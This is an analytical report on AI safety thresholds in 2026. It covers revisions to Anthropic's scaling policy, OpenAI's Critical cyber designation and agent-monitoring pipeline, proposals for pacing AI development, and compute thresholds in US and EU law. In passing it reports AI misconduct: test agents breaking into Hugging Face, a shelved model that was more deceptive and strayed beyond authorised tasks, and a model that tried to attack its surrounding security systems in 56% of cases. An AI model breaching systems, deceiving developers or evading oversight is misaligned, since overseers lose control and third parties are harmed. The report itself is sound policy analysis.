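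Anthropic also does not count the second test as met if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it equally. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady overall progress is some evidence against that. But the obstacles could ease later, after AI had taken over much of the work. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and by July the threshold was on its third wording in five months.

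Redefining a threshold does not always make a rule looser. In May 2026, version 3.3 broadened the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon from those with the potential to do far more damage than Covid-19 to those that could do comparable damage. But it also set a higher bar for the model's capability, which must now be enough to replace expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have.

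The policy's triggers may have had an effect again in November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic announced it had activated part of the policy shortly before going public. This second-hand account is weak evidence about how the new rules work under pressure.

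### Goals without a duty to stop

Mowshowitz accepts that a company is more likely to meet goals it publishes. But he objects that when meeting a goal requires a large sacrifice, the company can decide the goal was unwise, and outsiders have little basis for holding it to an aspiration. He argues that public anger over broken promises enforced the old policy, yet Karnofsky treats that anger as a reason to make fewer promises. Mowshowitz also fears that Anthropic will invest too little in protection beforehand if it does not face the prospect of having to stop.

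He credits the company with admitting the change before it needed to break the old rule. But he thinks people relied on the earlier promises when they decided whether to trust Anthropic or work there. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied their hands. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, acknowledged that many staff, including himself, had presented the commitments as firmer than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement.

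Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but the argument would have been equally valid under the old policy, which was meant to settle the question before the company faced competitive pressure.

In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports and Roadmaps but worried that giving up yes-or-no thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. Version 3.0 fits a continuous view of progress better than earlier versions did, because it describes risk by degrees and updates the description every few months. Each report may therefore look only slightly worse than the one before.

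A developer that will not stop development needs safeguards that take effect at a much lower capability level. Yet Anthropic gave up its general duty to stop and, in the same revision, replaced its lower research threshold with a higher one. The Roadmap offsets this only to the extent that its goals produce adequate protection before AI reaches the new threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI at that level.

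Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but came to support it on balance. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because a promise that nobody intends to keep encourages a company to play down its risks. Their support depends on a prediction that Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway. They concede that the promise made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a Risk Report will not cause the same alarm as a pause.

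They also think Anthropic could, without giving up much, have kept more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They worry that other developers will follow Anthropic in dropping firm commitments but won't produce similar reports.

The history partly supports both arguments. The old policy led to real work on safeguards that Anthropic could manage, and no public record shows that it ever forced the company to pause. The company repeatedly revised demanding requirements as they came closer to taking effect. Karnofsky can cite this as evidence that the commitments were badly designed, and Mowshowitz can cite it as evidence that the company loosens commitments once they begin to constrain it. Either way, the duty to stop had restrained Anthropic less than its wording suggested, so the immediate loss of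 safety in February 2026 was probably small. The larger loss is that outsiders no longer have a fixed standard for judging whether a future decision is a breach.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Experts had expected many of these problems. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a survey by GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. Of the 379 specialists invited, 166 responded in September and October 2024, before any of the precautionary decisions of 2025. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

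| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Capability thresholds should show when extra safeguards are needed | 1.21 |
| Weaknesses in current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and assess | 1.21 |
| It is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities | 1.13 |
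| A company should pause if it passes a capability threshold and cannot add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were much more confident that thresholds should trigger safeguards than that they should determine whether to pause, which was among the most divisive statements in the survey. Anthropic's experience followed the same pattern. People in the private sector were less concerned about weak tests, averaging 0.67 on that statement compared with 1.46 for everyone else.

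The survey cannot show that thresholds are a good idea, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and they acknowledge that the questions may have suggested they were. Only 116 people completed the questionnaire, and many respondents belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts.

Anthropic's outside verification still falls well short of what the respondents wanted. Williams and Freund compare the new system to a company marking its own homework. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR was questioning the methods behind the Risk Reports by October 2026. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside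 review.

Karnofsky defends the high bar by pointing out that no established organisation does this work and that many candidate reviewers have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic has begun trial reviews in the meantime. But it decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold, and therefore whether the main requirement for an outside review applies.

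## The safety measures of 2026 and what set them off

Capability thresholds were only one of the reasons AI companies gave for the safety measures they took in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the following months, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI was speeding up its own development. The table lists nine measures the two companies took or announced from August to November, with the triggers they named.

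| Date | Company | Measure | Trigger the company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Tightened security around Astra, an unreleased model, and paused work on it that fell short | Capability threshold: it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | Incident, possible capability threshold and speed of progress |
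| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework | Incident, possible capability threshold and speed of progress |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Designated Astra as Critical and limited access to its strongest cyber abilities | Capability threshold |
| By 12 September | Anthropic | Promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have | Speed of progress and incident |
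| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (date of the news report) | Failed test: the model fell short in alignment tests |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Published guidance on safety cases for training | A "new era" in AI, with no single threshold or incident |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | A higher safety standard for the next generation; the company denied that an incident was the cause |
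| 30 November | Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research | Speed of progress: the risk of runaway self-improvement |

The companies cited a capability threshold as a trigger for four of the nine measures, the speed of progress for four, and the Hugging Face incident for three. Most of OpenAI's measures arose from its work on Astra, so the nine are not independent of one another.

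Only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed a failed test. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A capability threshold could have missed this problem, because a new version can be less trustworthy without being more capable.

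The guidance on safety cases doesn't depend on a capability threshold either. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This duty would apply whether or not anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. But people could still dispute which runs count as frontier runs and whether the argument is good enough, and OpenAI called aviation-level rigour an aspiration.

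### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached High needed strong safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development.

A model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if it could either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

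When OpenAI published this version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it left its most demanding level partly undefined, as Anthropic had done with its higher safety levels. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and said the Critical one sounded extremely high.

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

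OpenAI therefore acted without being certain that Astra had reached the threshold, as Anthropic had done with biological weapons the year before. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule exactly. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra had met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. A strict reader could argue that OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had a complete Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt applied only to a model that had reached the threshold, and that it had only failed to rule out that Astra had done so.

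As Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI kept its definition essentially the same but changed the safeguards around the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it required monitoring of every use with tools.

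Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

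The revision of the Preparedness Framework was much less concrete. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company concluded the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to combine safeguards for training and release but gave no new wording for the framework. Two weeks later, it still used the old threshold in its decision about Astra.

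OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for that decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

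A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have disputed this evidence. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", and OpenAI's published examples of unknown flaws come from a small number of programs. OpenAI still decided that Astra met the threshold, and any dispute over the wording caused little visible delay. The designation also did not depend on whether Astra was AGI, which people were debating at the same time.

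Most of the safeguards came before the designation. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and in a test with jailbreaks it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models had extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, but Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

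These were the company's own tests, and good results for one model do not guarantee good results for the next. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but less than a month later news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment.

OpenAI released Astra to the public only after the safeguards were in place, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

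OpenAI staff were working with a possibly Critical model before the August controls existed, because Astra must have gained at least some of its cyber abilities before the tests that led to those controls. OpenAI could have started preparing when it wrote the rule in April 2025, or when a model reached High in February 2026, but its August announcements describe requirements that it was still defining and putting into practice.

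Astra is therefore evidence that a threshold can focus attention, because the possibility of crossing it led OpenAI to act within days and delay parts of the model's development. Astra also gives some support to the claim that thresholds delay action, because OpenAI still had substantial work to do when it needed the rule, nearly 16 months after publishing it. But OpenAI has not said that it waited because the threshold was distant, and cost or competing work may explain the late preparation.

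### Did the incident or the threshold prompt action?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up problems they have long neglected. He described three streams that develop largely independently: the problems people notice, the policies specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Change becomes more likely when someone connects all three during a policy window, which may be brief. A disaster or similar focusing event can help open a window by drawing attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought such events rarely did this alone and usually reinforced an existing worry.

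Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect on policy depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use it to press for change.

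If the theory applies to AI companies, measures should cluster soon after an incident, and companies should mostly adopt ideas that already exist. The incident's influence should then fade.

The timing fits fairly well with the Hugging Face incident having set off the measures. OpenAI paused some research uses of its frontier models immediately after the incident, and five of the nine measures in the table date from 7 August to 12 September. But Astra's test results alone explain two of those five, and Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI would probably have tightened its security around Astra anyway, since it had a written rule about Critical models.

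The prediction about existing ideas has better support. OpenAI already monitored some of its internal agents, and after the incident it extended monitoring to much more of its research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The idea of limiting the speed of AI development was not new either, since campaigners had called for a pause in 2023.

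Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had also seen in the Hugging Face incident what misaligned agents might do. He acknowledged that the incident did minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. That fear made the incident a sign of greater harm in Birkland's sense.

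The incident reinforced a worry Amodei already had, as Kingdon would expect. Amodei also thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. In this way, an event at one company can prompt action at another, whereas a capability threshold in OpenAI's framework does not bind Anthropic.

By the end of November, the July incident seemed to matter less. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident. He presented it as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard. The July incident may still have influenced the delay indirectly, since it had helped persuade him that higher standards were necessary.

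Crossing a capability threshold fits Birkland's definition poorly. A company discovers the crossing privately and can usually decide when to tell the public. The crossing may also be gradual or doubtful, as with Astra. Announcing it can still help open a policy window. In a September policy statement, OpenAI cited Astra's capabilities and early signs of faster AI research as reasons to act, and described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards".

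The evidence from 2026 suggests that the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to place its strictest requirements on a particular model, while the incident exposed weaknesses in how it ran its research, including work on models below the Critical level. However, OpenAI learned of both within a few weeks and cited both in explaining the training pause, so nobody can tell from this record how long the pause would have been with only one of them.

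The reasons in the table also come from the companies themselves, which look better announcing a precaution than admitting to commercial or political pressure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei's November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when calls for restrictions on AI were growing in Washington. Either fact could have affected the timing, though neither shows that his stated reasons were false.

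There is no good comparison case for OpenAI. The ideal would be a similar company that had an equally capable model but no incident, or had an incident but no written threshold. Anthropic doesn't qualify because it reacted to OpenAI's incident, had less severe incidents of its own, and already used thresholds under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Focusing-event theory is also mainly about governments, which usually need to persuade many more people than a chief executive does before they can act.

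### The two proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on AI development on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *People must remain in control of the future* (Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, 2026) proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

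Amodei's speed limit would require a developer that builds a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is an experiment with the same idea.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 90 days and would normally use it for capabilities research immediately. With a 14-day wait, researchers would have to use the previous model about 16% of the time. With a 60-day wait, the share would be 67%, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one model behind. People could also use the wait to study the new model before it influenced its successor.

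Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum and objects to treating it as something that either is or isn't happening. At one end, AI helps with routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other, AI builds its successor, which builds another, without human involvement or understanding. With a waiting period, no one has to say where on the spectrum self-improvement begins, and inspectors could easily count the days.

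They would still have to decide when to start counting. A developer could call a model unfinished while already using it, or split a large improvement into several small ones and argue that none made the model "significantly" more capable. People could also disagree about which uses improve capabilities. A model that finds errors in training code might make the next model both safer and more capable, so banning this work could delay safety research.

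According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei also supports blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, which is similar to OpenAI's proposal. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that governments should have the power to block models but sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls, because people know so little about how to assess the risks.

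*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the two principles of OpenAI's plan. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks this amounts to having no limits. His criticism would be fair if companies could raise each limit whenever they reached it, but weaker if they had to prove their safeguards to someone who could refuse to let them continue.

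As one measure for such limits, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear in a text, its loss is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers could use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

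Perplexity has an advantage over the computation limits Aguirre proposed because it should reveal at least part of the improvement from better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation alone for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing.

Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but considers it an incomplete basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A model could therefore stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still become more dangerous.

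Companies would also need to agree on the text. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, which other companies cannot use unless OpenAI shares it. A shared text would have to stay out of every developer's training data, because a model that has memorised it will appear more capable than it is. Most importantly, a perplexity score does not show whether a model can plan a cyberattack, so someone would have to decide which score calls for which safeguard.

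OpenAI's figures show how quickly a limit on pretraining loss can come into force. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of those figures for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. A developer that set a limit 0.1 below its current loss and expected the old rate to continue would have planned for about four and a half years of preparation, but at the new rate it would have had less than eight months.

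With a loss limit, faster progress means that a company must prove sooner that its safeguards are adequate. A waiting period stays the same length unless somebody extends it, even if a company makes more progress during it. But regulators can enforce a waiting period without agreeing on how to measure danger, while OpenAI's proposal requires them to judge both a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards.

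The self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how difficult the first of these judgements can be. A model reached Critical if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace continued for several months. People could disagree about what makes a research scientist superhuman. The speed test is easier to measure, but three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress before anyone could confirm that the pace had lasted.

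### How much time a delay buys

Amodei considers a six-week delay in pretraining very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, the AI Futures Project's model projects that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because research continues while pretraining is delayed.

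The same model gives larger effects for waiting periods, because a company would have to repeat them with each new model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The 60-to-90-day estimate also assumes that developers apply the wait to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. If companies could exempt minor upgrades, the effect might be much smaller.

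The AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's measures but thought they did not go far enough. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. If China refused, the project would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

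The estimate of two to three days measures how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic delayed mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If six weeks is enough to finish important security work, the delay could be valuable even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic said it would wait longer if necessary, but it did not tie the delay to a published capability threshold, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the new standard is high enough or whether the company has met it.

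In his September essay, Amodei also explains why an earlier slowdown might have achieved less. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not deceive people or act as agents well enough for researchers to learn much about controlling more advanced ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

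This is a good argument against pausing too early to do alignment research, but it applies much less to safeguards that can be studied without a capable model. A company could have started improving its protection against theft in 2023, and a government could have started training inspectors and deciding who would have the authority to stop a dangerous training run.

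## Thresholds in AI law

Governments began setting legal thresholds for frontier AI in 2023, measured in computation. President Biden's executive order of that October, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all place duties on developers who train models using more than a stated number of operations.

| Measure | Compute figure | Revenue test | Main duties | Passed | In force |
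|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training plans and share safety test results | Signed 30 October 2023 | Reporting from January 2024; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 | None | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 13 June 2024 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
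| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the strictest duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Legislature June 2025; signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

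The executive order was the quickest of the four to take effect and the easiest to undo. Congress had not voted on it, so President Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office.

The two state laws, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), share most of their wording. In both states, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework.

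The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale yet could train a model far above 10^26 operations, and neither state would require a framework from it. The first version of New York's law used a compute-based test to identify large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

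### Why legislators count operations

Developers reserve chips and plan training runs in advance, so they can know that a model will pass a compute threshold before anyone can test the model. *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives this as a reason for the EU's procedure, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can then try to show that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

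How much warning this gives depends on the training run. If a run lasts 70 days and the developer settled its plans a month earlier, regulators get roughly three months' notice. They can arrange tests in that time, but a safeguard that takes a year to build will still be late.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must favour definitions that let a developer know early whether it is covered, that are simple to apply and that outsiders can check. A threshold based on computation does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders may find it hard to check.

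*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training computation. One starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but achieves 40% of that. The total is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. The other method uses the model's size and the amount of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens also needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

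The developer knows all these numbers, but an outsider has to guess some of them. An outsider who assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed would get 0.9 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was below the threshold. Both calculations also leave out the computation used to produce artificial training data, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* includes in the total.

### What the figure misses

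A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, as would the cap Aguirre proposes. If the computation needed for a given performance has kept halving every eight months, an ability that took 10^26 operations in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, would take about 9 × 10^24 by December 2026. A developer could then build a model with that ability without reaching even the EU's lower threshold.

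Developers have been using more computation, so more models cross the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can change it without a new law, but the European Commission's *Article 51* still gave 10^25 in late July 2026.

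A single compute threshold cannot account for both of these trends, because one requires raising it and the other requires lowering it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so by that definition the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears. To keep covering such models as they take less compute to train, the threshold would have to fall.

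The argument over the threshold figure fits the claim that thresholds invite disputes about definitions. But it has not visibly delayed a safeguard, because the current figure applies until the Commission changes it.

Training computation also stays the same when people find better ways to use a finished model. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents improved on single agents by a factor of 4.3 in a test involving software vulnerabilities. A general threshold can also miss specialised models. The executive order tried to address this with a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, but neither state law has an equivalent.

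Of the four measures, SB 53 most clearly puts off action on some risks. In its findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Lawmakers waited partly because the danger seemed distant, but they also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

### Capability and superintelligence as legal triggers

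No known law imposes a duty that begins when a test shows a specific dangerous capability. The EU comes closest. Under Article 51, a model below the compute threshold can still fall under the strictest rules if evaluations show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But this test measures a model's capabilities relative to those of competing models, rather than the harm the model could help someone do.

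California and New York instead let each company write its own triggers. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and it must follow its own framework. If it promises in the framework to apply a certain safeguard at a certain test result, breaking that promise is illegal. But the developer can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a demanding threshold, much as Anthropic removed one from its policy in February 2026. Newman and colleagues object to this kind of arrangement and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds.

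An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, included a more direct capability test. It exempted developers from the full duties if they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists removing this exemption among its proposed amendments.

The final version of California's SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut such a model down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group on frontier AI, according to the committee analysis of *SB 53* (2025).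 A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

No law is known to impose duties on developers that depend on the arrival of AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. But the bill would require developers to submit a model for government testing once its training passed 10^26 operations, whether or not anyone thought the model was superintelligent. The bill went to a Senate committee and has not become law.

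In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that might approach or achieve AGI. The deadline for setting it up was a calendar date in April 2026, so the Pentagon had to start preparing without first deciding whether AGI was near.

The state laws also use incidents as triggers, and the definitions of those incidents are open to dispute too. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a duty to report a similar event would probably depend on a different clause. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless the developer was running a test designed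 to provoke such behaviour. Companies have 15 days to report, and in that time their lawyers could contest nearly every part of that wording.

### Did if-then commitments crowd out regulation?

Habryka thinks people working on AI safety spent years asking governments for the wrong thing. Replying to Karnofsky's essay on Anthropic's new policy, he recalled that about three years earlier, some of them wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and to seek rules that would slow it directly. Others preferred if-then commitments, because a sceptic could accept a duty that would begin only if the danger appeared.

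According to Habryka, most of the effort went into the second plan. He argues that it produced no clear tests for the "if" and no binding duty for the "then". He would have preferred campaigns for legal liability, taxes on chips, extensive audits or moratoriums on data centres. He also wanted people to argue directly to policymakers that AI poses an existential risk, because those who took the subject seriously usually found their own reasons to act.

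Karnofsky agreed that political will had fallen well short of his hopes, but he thought this was an even stronger argument against calling for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest in slowing AI right away. He noted that compute thresholds had won support as grounds for reporting, but that hardly anyone in power wanted to limit the size of training runs. Like Amodei, he thought a global pause in 2023 would have been too early, preventing almost no catastrophic risk and depriving researchers of many chances to learn about alignment.

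The laws support Habryka's point about missing triggers, since none of the three, in the EU, California and New York, requires a specific safeguard at a specific level of dangerous capability. Under the two state laws, companies must follow the thresholds they write, but they can change them. The EU's rules also resemble the direct regulation Habryka wanted. Every developer with a model above the EU's threshold must evaluate it and reduce systemic risks, even if no one has proved the model dangerous. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

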